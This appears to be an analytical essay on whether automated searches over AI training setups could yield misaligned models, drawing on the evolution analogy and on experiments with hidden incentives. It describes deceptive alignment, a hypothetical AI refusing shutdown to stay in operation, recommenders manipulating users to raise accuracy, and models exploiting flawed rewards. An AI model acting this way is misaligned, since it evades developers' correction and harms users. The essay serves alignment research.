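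Fitness was missing from the rewards for a practical reason. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading genes. To learn not to stub a toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. An innate dislike of pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Early humans also could not have discovered DNA from what they saw and heard, so to value their own genes they would have needed an innate model of DNA. A liking for food needs much less built in, because the senses already detect food. This reasoning isn't specific to biology, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward such substitutes to grow as environments become more complex.

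### The argument

1. Natural selection produced brains that pursue many things other than fitness. (About evolution.)
2. The five features caused this, and not some peculiarity of biology. (About evolution.)
3. An outer loop typically scores trained models and influences their goals by changing how they learn. (About machine learning.)
4. Some outer loops also choose the inner objective, which need not mention the outer criterion. (About machine learning.)
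5. As models learn more on their own, their learning will outweigh the selection of setups, and people will correct it less. (Conjecture.)
6. Sufficiently capable models will act in situations unlike any in which developers tested them, and their alignment will not carry over. (Conjecture.)

If all six hold, outer loops could produce capable models whose goals match neither the outer criterion nor the developers' intentions. The search itself might be harmless, since a program that compares scores does not plan. Hubinger and colleagues warn of a similar problem one level down, where the safety properties of a base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer it produces.

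The second premise is hard to test because evolution produced a technological species only once. Its best support is that some of the features, such as selection by outcomes, would make goals hard to control in any system.

### Which features a search could share

Most outer loops rank a candidate by its score alone. Zoph and Le's controller, for instance, learned from one number per network. Such a number can reveal very little about goals, as with the maze-solver that might have been heading for the end or for the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues describe one choice nested inside another. In simplified form:

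chosen weights = the weights whose behavior scores highest on the base objective

behavior = whatever scores highest on the mesa-objective inside those weights

The mesa-objective affects the choice of weights only through behavior. An outer loop is one step further away, because it chooses only the setup.

Developers could make an outer loop evaluate more than behavior. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested a meta-learner trained specifically to prevent mismatched goals, though they thought this was beyond existing techniques. The agent in doubleAI's experiments inspects a network's internals, but it looks for missing skills, not unwanted goals.

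Any search that leaves the weights to training also shapes values only indirectly. Population-based training is a partial exception, since it copies weights. Hubinger and colleagues describe a further effect in evolution, which they call an information funnel. The genome is much smaller than the brain it has to specify, and this favors compact designs. A general ability to search for good actions is more compact than a long list of fixed responses, so the funnel may have favored mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each weight directly. But they add that one might appear in meta-learning over architectures, where a single policy for designing networks has to work for many problems. This is the closest they come to the pessimistic view of outer loops, and the remark concerns whether mesa-optimizers arise, not which goals they would have.

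Searches differ in whether the inner objective includes the outer criterion. In ordinary hyperparameter search, the two are nearly the same measure applied to different data. A search resembles evolution more when it writes the inner objective, as in AutoRL, whose agents changed the reward, or in the learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered. A reward that gives frequent, easily computed feedback may train a model faster than one based directly on the outer criterion, just as animals learn faster from pain than they would from calculations about descendants. The outer loop would then keep the substitute reward, and experiments with evolved rewards can test whether learners come to pursue that substitute for its own sake.

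Unlike early humans, an AI model may be able to learn what its makers selected for. Knowing this would not by itself make the model adopt that goal, since few people who understand natural selection make fitness their own goal. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model understands the base objective and satisfies it during training only so that training won't modify the model's own goals.

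They offer a simple model of why optimization might move into the learner. Suppose a base optimizer can apply P units of optimization across N situations, each of which calls for different behavior. It can tune the behavior for each situation separately, or it can produce a learner that does x units of optimization in whatever situation it meets. If producing that learner costs f(x), the total for each situation is:

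(P − f(x)) / N + x

Let P be 10,000 and, for illustration, let f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the total is highest at x = 5, and tuning supplies nearly all of the roughly 1,000 units. With 100 situations, the total is highest at x = 50, and the learner supplies 40% of the 125 units. Hubinger and colleagues say the model rests on questionable simplifications. The model describes a base optimizer, but an outer loop that scores setups on many different tasks would face a similar trade-off.

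Today's searches, including AutoRL, already change setups much less often than training changes weights. But frequency is a poor measure of influence, because one change to the reward can redirect all the training that follows.

Current practice differs most from evolution in how easily training can be corrected. AutoRL's agents monitor a run and can change the reward halfway through, and developers can stop any run they dislike. The pessimistic case depends on correction becoming harder, perhaps because models keep learning after release or work too fast for people to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, draws a parallel with human culture, which natural selection restrained to some extent. Monastic communities, for example, limited their own size. But selection restrained culture better when culture changed slowly, and oversight might likewise fail for models that learn quickly,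 even if it works for slower ones.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known statement of the conjecture that alignment would not carry over is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Soares predicted that some AI system would start to do well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment would fail to generalize with its abilities. He called this the sharp left turn. He mainly compared it to human evolution, because people kept their old desires and invented condoms even after they could reason about genetic fitness.

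Soares expects the same of AI because a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning from many different tasks, so training on almost any of them pushes it toward general competence. He argues that training doesn't push as strongly toward the goals its developers want, because competence is useful for nearly any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, similarly argues that training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but can't correct a wrong goal that leads to good behavior in every test.

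Soares describes a fictional company that trains its systems to follow instructions, accept shutdown and give good answers to moral questions. The systems pass every test. Then one system becomes far more capable and stops accepting shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal it might have.

Soares discusses how developers train AI systems, not how they search over training setups, so applying his argument to outer loops extends it. He calls recursive self-improvement one possible route to a sharp left turn, but it isn't his subject either. If the outer criterion is a benchmark score, the search keeps setups under which abilities carry over to the benchmark's problems, whether or not good goals carry over to new situations. A successful search could therefore make the sharp left turn happen sooner without making it any safer.

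The evidence for the turn is limited. Soares relies on a single case, the human one, and says he is summarizing his position more than arguing for it. He also expects that most of the available warning signs have already appeared, so skeptics may see nothing that would change their minds until it is too late. He grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee problems and adjust training.

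Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison with evolution central to a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers, the chapter uses evolution to argue against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI. One example, recounted in Lawfare, is that humans crave ice cream and Doritos even though evolution favored survival and reproduction. This comparison, too, is between evolution and the training of weights. The book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* likens natural selection to gradient descent because both "blindly adjust inner parameters" to get a required behavior. Another page, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, points out that natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it. That point does apply to outer loops, since a search can keep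 a setup that scores well even if nobody knows why it works.

### AI research as a form of culture

Mowshowitz's reply to Pope bears more directly on outer loops. Pope had attributed the rapid growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned instead of losing it at death. Pope argued that AI training already preserves such knowledge, so we should not expect a similar jump in AI. Mowshowitz answered that AIs doing AI research resemble humans working out how to train other humans, and that AIs seeking new training data resemble humans preparing lessons for their children. By Pope's own account, such activities made human progress so fast. Human-level AI researchers could also run as many copies at machine speed.

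An AI researcher that rewrites training setups is part of an outer loop, so this reply is relevant to automated search, but it mainly concerns how fast abilities would grow. Mowshowitz separately expects current alignment techniques to fail at higher capability levels, which the comparison with culture does not establish. Pope replied that the similarity is low for AI research and moderate for gathering data. However, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* accepts that a truly two-level process would necessarily take a sharp left turn once its learners could build on one another's progress.

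### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes doubts that natural selection closely matches AI development, as he had argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In a January 2025 review of the debate, he replaced natural selection with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pleasure from sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts some settings and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Some stay indoors playing video games because of a drive she intended to make them climb hills and survey the land.

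The story matters for outer loops because Ev has foresight, which evolution lacked, and is still surprised. Her tests in Africa are in effect a small outer loop, although Byrnes says little about them. He compares Ev with human programmers and, as in his earlier essay, gives automated searches only a minor role.

Byrnes traces the surprise to people generating ideas, selecting the better ones and continuing to build on them, which creates situations that no earlier test covered. He thought the AI models available in early 2025 hardly did all three without human help. AutoRL now does all three, but only to improve a training run, as measured by a test that people choose.

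Other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, have argued that evolution did not fail so badly, since humans are numerous and most still want children. Byrnes replies that whether Ev would be pleased or appalled depends on exactly what she wanted, but that she did not foresee the result in either case. He takes more seriously the objection that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems, inspect them and intervene, and he accepts that this makes a considerable difference. He remains mostly pessimistic because he expects people to build AIs that make discoveries without a human checking each step, and those AIs would keep encountering options that their developers had never considered.

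## The view that evolution's failure does not carry over

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope considers evolution nearly useless as evidence about AI. In his April 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argued that the sudden growth of human abilities and the gap between human goals and genetic fitness both had specific causes that AI developers have no reason to reproduce. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the essay a first prize in a contest that year.

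Pope, too, was mainly writing about ordinary training. But his argument depends on evolution's two-level structure, so it applies to outer loops more directly than most of the pessimists' writing does.

### The arithmetic of lost learning

In most animal species, Pope argues, each generation learns throughout its life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection then shifts the species' genes slightly. In humans, one step of this cycle is different because culture passes part of what one generation learns to the next.

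Pope estimates the effect with numbers that he considers conservative. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, that a generation lasts 20 years and that one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture:

updates per generation = 2 per second × just over 600 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion

updates preserved by culture = 1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 120,000

Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes.

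This result could hold despite a large error in the guessed fraction. If only one part in a million passed into culture, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster. The choice of unit is a weaker point, because a change in one brain and a shift in the genes of a whole population are very different events. Pope counts them without measuring how much useful information each adds, though he says a brain update probably adds more.

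Pope thinks this one bottleneck explains the jump in human abilities. In his account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, but this mattered little while each generation's learning was lost. Culture then let people accumulate knowledge across generations, using an enormous capacity for learning that they already had. Evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture during this period. Pope also thinks people became capable in so many fields because each generation widened the range of things the next could learn. He therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in an AI's generality without a similar widening of its training data.

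Pope finds no comparable waste in AI development. A model keeps what it learns throughout a training run, and developers put most of their computing power into one large model instead of spreading it over millions of small ones. They discard their tuning runs, but Pope doubted that all the tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run. If he was right, recovering everything from the discarded runs would at most have doubled the learning available, whereas a brain makes about a billion updates for each step of evolutionary selection. That was a guess from 2023, and developers may now spend a different share of their computing power on search.

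Developers also usually start each new generation of models from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If the factor were ten, all of a model's predecessors together would have used only about 11% as much computing power as the model itself.

### Three conditions for repeating the jump

According to Pope, a developer could repeat the human jump for the same reasons only by doing three things:

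1. Create an inner optimizer whose loss makes no mention of human values or objectives.
2. Give this inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer one has.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

By "inner optimizer", Pope means a brain's learning process, which corresponds to the inner loop and not to a mesa-optimizer. Brains learn by reducing prediction errors and seeking innate rewards, and neither refers to genetic fitness. Pope compares meeting all three conditions to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions, because none of them would build a car that way.

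Pope knew that researchers had tried two-level methods such as neural architecture search and meta-learning. He thought developers would avoid a difference of several orders of magnitude between the levels because it would be inefficient even for someone who cared only about capabilities. His main example was MAML, which searches for good starting weights. By his account, it used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and a later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, achieved about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop's work removed. He also cited OpenAI's statement that extensive tuning isn't feasible for very large runs. OpenAI had instead predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

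Pope concedes that a truly two-level process, in which each learner starts from scratch, takes billions of steps and disappears after one outer step, would take a sharp left turn. He also calls the near-total mismatch between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted consequence of two-level optimization. He and the pessimists therefore agree about what such a process would do but disagree about whether anyone will build one.

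#### A search that writes the reward

The jump in abilities and the mismatch in goals need not occur together. The jump depends on a large amount of learning being wasted, whereas the mismatch depends on what the inner objective rewards. A search can produce an inner objective that rewards the wrong things even when little learning is wasted.

Pope discusses such a case in a reply to a reader. He imagines an outer loop that searches for a reward function F such that models trained on F score well on a separate criterion C. He thinks the outcome depends on whether F rewards success on C itself or only things that happened to accompany it in the training environment. If F rewards only the latter, as evolution's innate rewards do, a new group of models trained on F in a new environment may learn to get the reward without doing well on C.

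AutoRL, whose agents revise the reward during training, is a search over F. It doesn't meet Pope's other two conditions, because its agents watch the run and intervene in it. But the risk that F and C diverge would remain if the agents checked only C, and only in the environment where they tuned F.

Pope expects human developers to do better than evolution for two reasons. First, they can directly reward what they want, which evolution could not do. Second, people acquired their values by learning from rewards like those evolution supplied, so such learning must be able to produce human values. The first reason applies less to a search that chooses the reward for its effect on benchmark scores.

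#### Whether the conditions are too strict

Mowshowitz objected that the conditions are stricter than a repeat of the failure would require. He asked why the inner optimizer must be billions of times stronger, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He also doubted that supervision had to be absent, because supervision that fails to control the inner optimizer would have the same result. These objections are strong if the list is read as a description of danger in general, but Pope offered it as a description of how the human case came about. He accepts that AI could advance quickly in other ways.

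Byrnes thought the conditions might hold for the whole field of AI even if no single developer met them. The field resembles an outer loop because researchers copy approaches that do well and abandon others, and some developers may take few precautions. Pope answered that no developer would suddenly have 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than everyone before. He added that nobody should want an AI to share the "values" of this outer loop, which amount to doing well on benchmarks and attracting funding. Nor should anyone want a model to share the criterion of an automated search. A model whose goals don't include a high benchmark score has failed to adopt that criterion, but this is harmful only if it also has goals its developers would reject.

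Another challenge came from a reader who suggested, in a later comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that reasoning models' very long chains of thought on hard problems more or less meet Pope's three conditions. A second reader pointed out that training can respond to the content of a chain of thought, while selection could never respond to what an animal saw or heard. Unlike a newborn, a model also begins each chain with whatever it has learned about human values. The second reader expected developers to eventually give up the ability to train on a chain's content, because human language may not be the most efficient medium for a model's reasoning.

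### What human values are evidence of

Pope holds that a person today is a fresh training run, not an old model in a new environment. If that is right, the modern taste for ice cream is weak evidence of how a trained AI will behave after release.

In a 2022 essay, Pope argued that researchers should instead study how individual people's values develop from their rewards and experiences. There are billions of people to study, whereas the human species evolved only once, and researchers can observe or even experiment on human learning today. He gave roughly 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and machine learning results. He later shifted much of the weight to machine learning.

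Pope also argued that selection can favor a trait only if it varies between individuals. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it more than another did, and selection could not favor valuing it. This obstacle does not apply to AI models that can learn what their developers want.

Pope finds people's values fairly predictable, though he doesn't conclude that people are well aligned with their rewards. In his thought experiment, someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to eliminate dogs after gaining great power. He admits that the outcome may depend on who gets the power.

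Mowshowitz found fresh training runs less reassuring than Pope did. If values depend heavily on the details of training, and developers keep changing the data and methods, each new system could end up with different values. An outer loop makes many such changes and tests each one only on what its criterion measures.

### People as designers of the learning algorithm

Pope argues that developers won't run a process like evolution because it wastes computing power. Byrnes argued in 2021 that they won't need to, because people are good at designing learning algorithms themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he rejects an analogy with three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and the inner algorithm alone is the finished AGI. He expected at least one of these to be missing.

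His first reason is historical. Engineers who wanted machines that fly by flapping their wings studied flying animals and the principles of flight rather than breeding generations of random machines. He also claimed that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm.

Byrnes argues that this should continue because automated search is well suited to algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and are simple enough for a person to write, because they rest on a few general principles.

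The time each run takes also limits how much a search can discover. Byrnes thought an early AGI would need weeks or months, perhaps more than a year, to build an understanding of the world from scratch. An outer loop that had to wait that long for each result would gather only dozens of bits of information, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new kind of learning. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, used many gigabytes of information.

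Short experiments ease this limit only slightly. If Karpathy's agent learned only whether to keep or discard each edit in its 700 experiments, it would gain at most 700 bits of information, or less than 100 bytes. Such an agent can still propose good designs because it has knowledge from training on human writing. In that respect it is more like Byrnes's human engineer than like natural selection.

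Byrnes's last argument is that an algorithm people understand can run several orders of magnitude faster than the same algorithm hidden in a neural network's weights. For example, a network produced by a search would sort a list through a long series of matrix multiplications, and ordinary sorting code would run far faster on the same chip. This argument is weak when applied to agents that write code, because their discoveries are already ordinary programs.

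The historical claim has also weakened since 2021. Oh and colleagues used automated search to discover a learning rule that outperformed hand-designed ones, although people still chose the structure of the network that expressed the rule.

The case Byrnes found hardest to exclude was that training might produce a model that already knows a great deal and can also extend its knowledge without limit, by methods its developers don't understand. He thought this unlikely, partly because developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the training algorithm and once inside the model. They could more easily let training continue while the system was in use.

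Byrnes wrote that he had no idea whether human design or an evolution-like search would make a beneficial AGI easier to build, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems with both. His case against the analogy is therefore less reassuring than Pope's.

### Whether culture explains the human jump

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied in October 2023 that Pope's account of human evolution was somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Many animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, inherit useful microbes and use structures that earlier generations built, such as beaver dams. Kulveit also noted that about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey do the same. He took this as a sign that monkeys can copy a great deal of behavior. If evolution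 had found so many ways to keep learning from being lost at death, it would be surprising if a vast amount was still being lost and only humans found a way to use it.

Kulveit suggested that the decisive change might have been the arrival of culture itself, a second evolutionary process in which ideas spread from brain to brain. Such a process can start abruptly, just as an epidemic begins when each infected person infects slightly more than one other. He illustrated the point with a fantasy world in which repeating a certain string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. These ancestors could easily have passed on 128 bits all along, but they lacked the right string, and finding it would cause a sudden jump.

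Pope answered that the animal channels are already full. Parents pass on a roughly fixed amount, so each generation begins with the same advantage and adds nothing to it. In symbols, let g be what selection adds per generation, c the fixed amount that parents pass on and k what culture adds per generation. After n generations, a species has:

with full channels: g × n + c

with growing culture: (g + k) × n

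If k is thousands of times larger than g, only the second species takes off. Kulveit was not persuaded, because apes can learn sign language from people and so appear to have been able to learn more than they were passing on. In his view, symbolic language was more like a software upgrade than a larger quantity of data.

Pope also narrowed his claim, writing that the human jump required both the reserve of unused learning and other factors. This version is easier to defend, and it still supports his conclusion if AI development has no similar reserve. Kulveit thought it might have one. People usually remember what they learn, but GPT-4 could learn a fact in one conversation and not know it in the next.

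In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes made the related criticism that Pope explains how people transmit ideas, but not how they judge which ideas are good and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI with the same ability could advance quickly without any reserve of wasted learning to draw on.

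A single historical case cannot settle the disagreement over culture, which is mostly about how fast abilities might grow. Kulveit largely did not address the second half of Pope's essay, which is about alignment. Even if Kulveit is right about early humans, Pope could still be right that human goals diverged from fitness because innate rewards left fitness out.

### A prediction about alignment methods

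Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, either by doing AI research or by improving its own training data. He expects these advances to be less abrupt than the human one and to leave time for experiments. He also makes the testable prediction that most alignment methods will keep working when the training recipe changes.

To support this claim, Pope listed eight alignment methods and eleven advances in capabilities. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The advances include better scaling rules, new optimizers and changes to the architecture. Pope expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs of method and advance. Some methods would need adjustment. For example, if developers let a model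 look up text in a database, they might have to retune its training on human feedback, but he thought ordinary engineering could handle this.

He made an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, since a new architecture may require new tools for inspecting it. He also argued that replacing one optimizer with another should hardly affect how kind a language model is, while changing the data could affect it a great deal. He considered it riskier for AI systems to repeatedly refine their own training data, because small effects could build up over many rounds.

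Critics replied that the listed advances were too modest. The pessimists expect alignment methods to fail when a model becomes much more capable, and a faster optimizer need not produce such a model. Stronger alignment methods might also be more fragile than the ones on Pope's list.

Pope proposed picking an alignment method and a capabilities advance at random, then measuring whether the advance makes the method less effective. One way to express the result is:

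effect of a method = safety score with the method − safety score without it

interference = effect under the old recipe − effect under the new recipe

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method raises a model's safety score from 40 to 90 under the old recipe and from 45 to 85 under the new one. Its effect falls from 50 points to 40, so the interference is 10 points. A loss of this size is consistent with Pope's prediction, but the prediction would be wrong if the effect fell close to zero.

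Testing the prediction for outer loops would require a different sample, because a search keeps the recipes that score well rather than changing them at random. If an alignment method lowers the score, the search may favor recipes that weaken the method.

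## The view that outer loops reveal incentives which ordinary training hides

A search over training setups can also change a model's behavior while its loss or reward stays the same. This can happen in very simple systems, and the argument does not depend on a comparison with evolution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argued that a measure of performance specifies only the result a developer wants. The learning algorithm helps determine how a system gets that result, so developers who change the algorithm also change part of the specification, perhaps without meaning to.

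The main example is a news site that trains a model to predict which articles its users will click. The model's accuracy goes up if its predictions improve, but also if its recommendations drive away users who are hard to predict, or change the interests of those who stay so that their clicks become easier to predict. The developers can't tell from accuracy alone which of these happened.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

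Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases in which a system's own outputs change the inputs it later receives. Inputs can also change for other reasons, as when a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is first used on snowy roads. Some auto-induced shift is welcome, since a system that warns drivers of collisions is supposed to make collisions rarer.

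Whether a system learns to exploit such a shift depends on more than whether doing so would pay, so they distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance.
- The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior at a rate above chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

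Developers routinely hide incentives, for example by keeping a test out of a model's training data so that the model can't memorize the answers. Memorizing them would still raise its score, so the incentive remains, and a careless change to the data could reveal it.

Hiding an incentive is also different from penalizing a behavior. If a news site hides from its model the incentive to change users' interests, people may still change their minds after reading a good article. A penalty on any change would reward the model for keeping people as they are, so Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive.

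Hidden incentives are hard to identify in large systems because a learner that is too weak or has trained too little may fail to pursue an incentive even when it has been revealed. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny tasks, which they call unit tests. The incentive in these tasks is so easy to exploit that if a learner doesn't exploit it, the incentive is probably hidden from that learner.

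### A game against one's own past

One unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 1/2, whatever the agent did before, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

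In this test, the developers want the agent to defect. They have set the training algorithm to count only present reward, and cooperating means giving up present reward to improve the agent's future situation. Short-sighted, or myopic, training might seem a safe way to stop a system from manipulating its future inputs, because such manipulation brings reward only later.

The agent consists of a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. Its discount factor, the weight given to later rewards, is 0.

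The reward table shows why the two loops can pull in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated in the last round. Then:

expected reward now = q − p/2 − 1/2

The inner loop can't change the past, so it treats q as fixed. Raising p then only lowers the reward, and training pushes the agent toward defection. An outer loop compares different agents. An agent's policy changes little from one round to the next, so q is usually close to p, and the formula becomes:

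expected reward now ≈ p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

Now a higher p is correlated with a higher reward. The outer loop can favor cooperators even if it evaluates only one round, because an agent that tends to cooperate probably cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the benefit.

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which repeatedly copies the better agents in a population over the worse ones, to tune the learning rate. They scored each agent by its reward in the final round before copying. Agents trained without an outer loop almost always learned to defect, but those trained with population-based training in a large population often cooperated.

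The effect grew with the size of the population, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, which the outer loop can then copy. More frequent copying also strengthened the effect, because it gave the outer loop more chances to act while the inner loop was pushing toward defection.

An example from the paper's appendix shows how cooperation can survive even though a defector always gains at first. Five agents cooperate, there is no inner loop, and after every round the best agent overwrites the worst. Then Agent 1 switches to defecting. Krueger and colleagues work out the first two rounds, and the same rules give the rest:

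| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 overwrites Agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 overwrites Agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites Agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites Agent 1 |
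| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites Agent 2 |

After round 5, all five agents cooperate again. Each defector gains once from the earlier cooperation and then suffers the consequences of its own defection.

This failure is the opposite of evolution's, because the agents end up doing what the outer loop selects for at the expense of the inner objective. The agents also don't need goals for this to happen, since one number can't represent a plan.

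### A prediction task with a side effect

The other unit test uses supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict given answers. In each round, the model guesses two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the model guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

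A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, the same guess removes an expected squared error of 1 from the next round. The model could therefore lower its long-run error by making a worse prediction now. Gradient descent doesn't produce this strategy because the gradient includes only the current round's error.

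Models trained by gradient descent alone passed the test. With population-based training and large populations, they often failed it, although the inner and outer loops used the same measure of error. Population-based training was designed to tune the learning rate, but it also changed what the models predicted.

### What makes an algorithm reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues suspected that population-based training reveals the incentive because it can select for results over a longer period and because it can exploit the correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. They tested these explanations with two other algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma.

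To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the agents' weights to increase the total reward over the last T rounds. Agents learned to cooperate in some of these experiments, but only when T was greater than 1. Optimizing over a longer period can therefore reveal the incentive without a population, but this can't explain why population-based training had the same effect when copying took place after every round.

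To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The agent again ignored future rewards and acted at random 10% of the time. If it has been cooperating for a while, the first defection brings 1/2 but each further one brings −1/2, so the estimate for defecting soon falls back. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent cooperated most of the time.

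To produce these failures, the researchers had to give each agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Cooperation then persisted even in runs of 50,000 rounds. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The Q-learning result shows that an ordinary choice between two algorithms can also reveal an incentive, even without an outer loop. More recent work supports the general point that algorithms affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimizers, even from the same starting weights. The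 Shampoo networks also represented the digits more compactly.

Test scores may not show such differences. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that training on financial data with different optimizers can produce different functions with statistically indistinguishable test losses. An outer loop that ranks optimizers by loss would have almost no basis for choosing between these functions, even if one behaved much worse in some situations. Neither paper tested for manipulation or other unsafe behavior.

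A change of algorithm can also make unwanted behavior less likely. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models by adding random noise to copies of their weights, only 30 at a time, and moving the weights toward the copies that earned more reward. When the task was to give concise answers, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while those trained with the evolutionary method behaved reasonably without one. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the evolutionary method rewarding a whole neighborhood of similar models, which is harder to exploit than a reward for a single model. Their method replaces the inner loop and doesn't search over setups, but it shows that selection among many models does not always reveal more incentives than gradient-based training.

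### A simulated news site

To see whether the effect could arise in something closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a user at random, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network predicts what the user will click, and the site puts one article at the top.
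3. The user clicks an article according to their interests.
4. The user's type becomes more or less loyal, depending on its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the topic of the top article increases.

Step 4 can change who visits the site, and step 5 changes what people click. The network is trained only to predict clicks, and the outer criterion is its accuracy. Neither measure refers to changes in users, but both improve if users become easier to predict.

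Krueger and colleagues ran 20 networks in parallel, each with its own copy of the site. In one condition, the networks trained separately. In the other, population-based training compared their accuracy every 10 steps and replaced the worse networks with copies of the better ones. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with the same random starting points in both conditions.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site.

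A more accurate recommender might change its audience more even without any new incentive, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop still caused more change when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong networks can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a developer who tests a search on small or weak models could miss the problem.

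The simulation can't show how common the effect is on real sites. Its rules guarantee that recommendations change users, and the measured effect is only the additional change. The result also required the types to be about equally common at the start and loyalty to change faster than interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs several learners in parallel and moves each one to a different copy of the environment after every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, the outer loop compares the learners before any of them returns to an environment it has influenced.

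In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates now improves the next round for whichever learner arrives next. In the formula for the expected reward, q becomes the probability that the previous occupant cooperated:

expected reward now = q(previous occupant) − p/2 − 1/2

Cooperating now lowers an agent's own score and raises a competitor's, so the outer loop favors defectors, just as the inner loop does.

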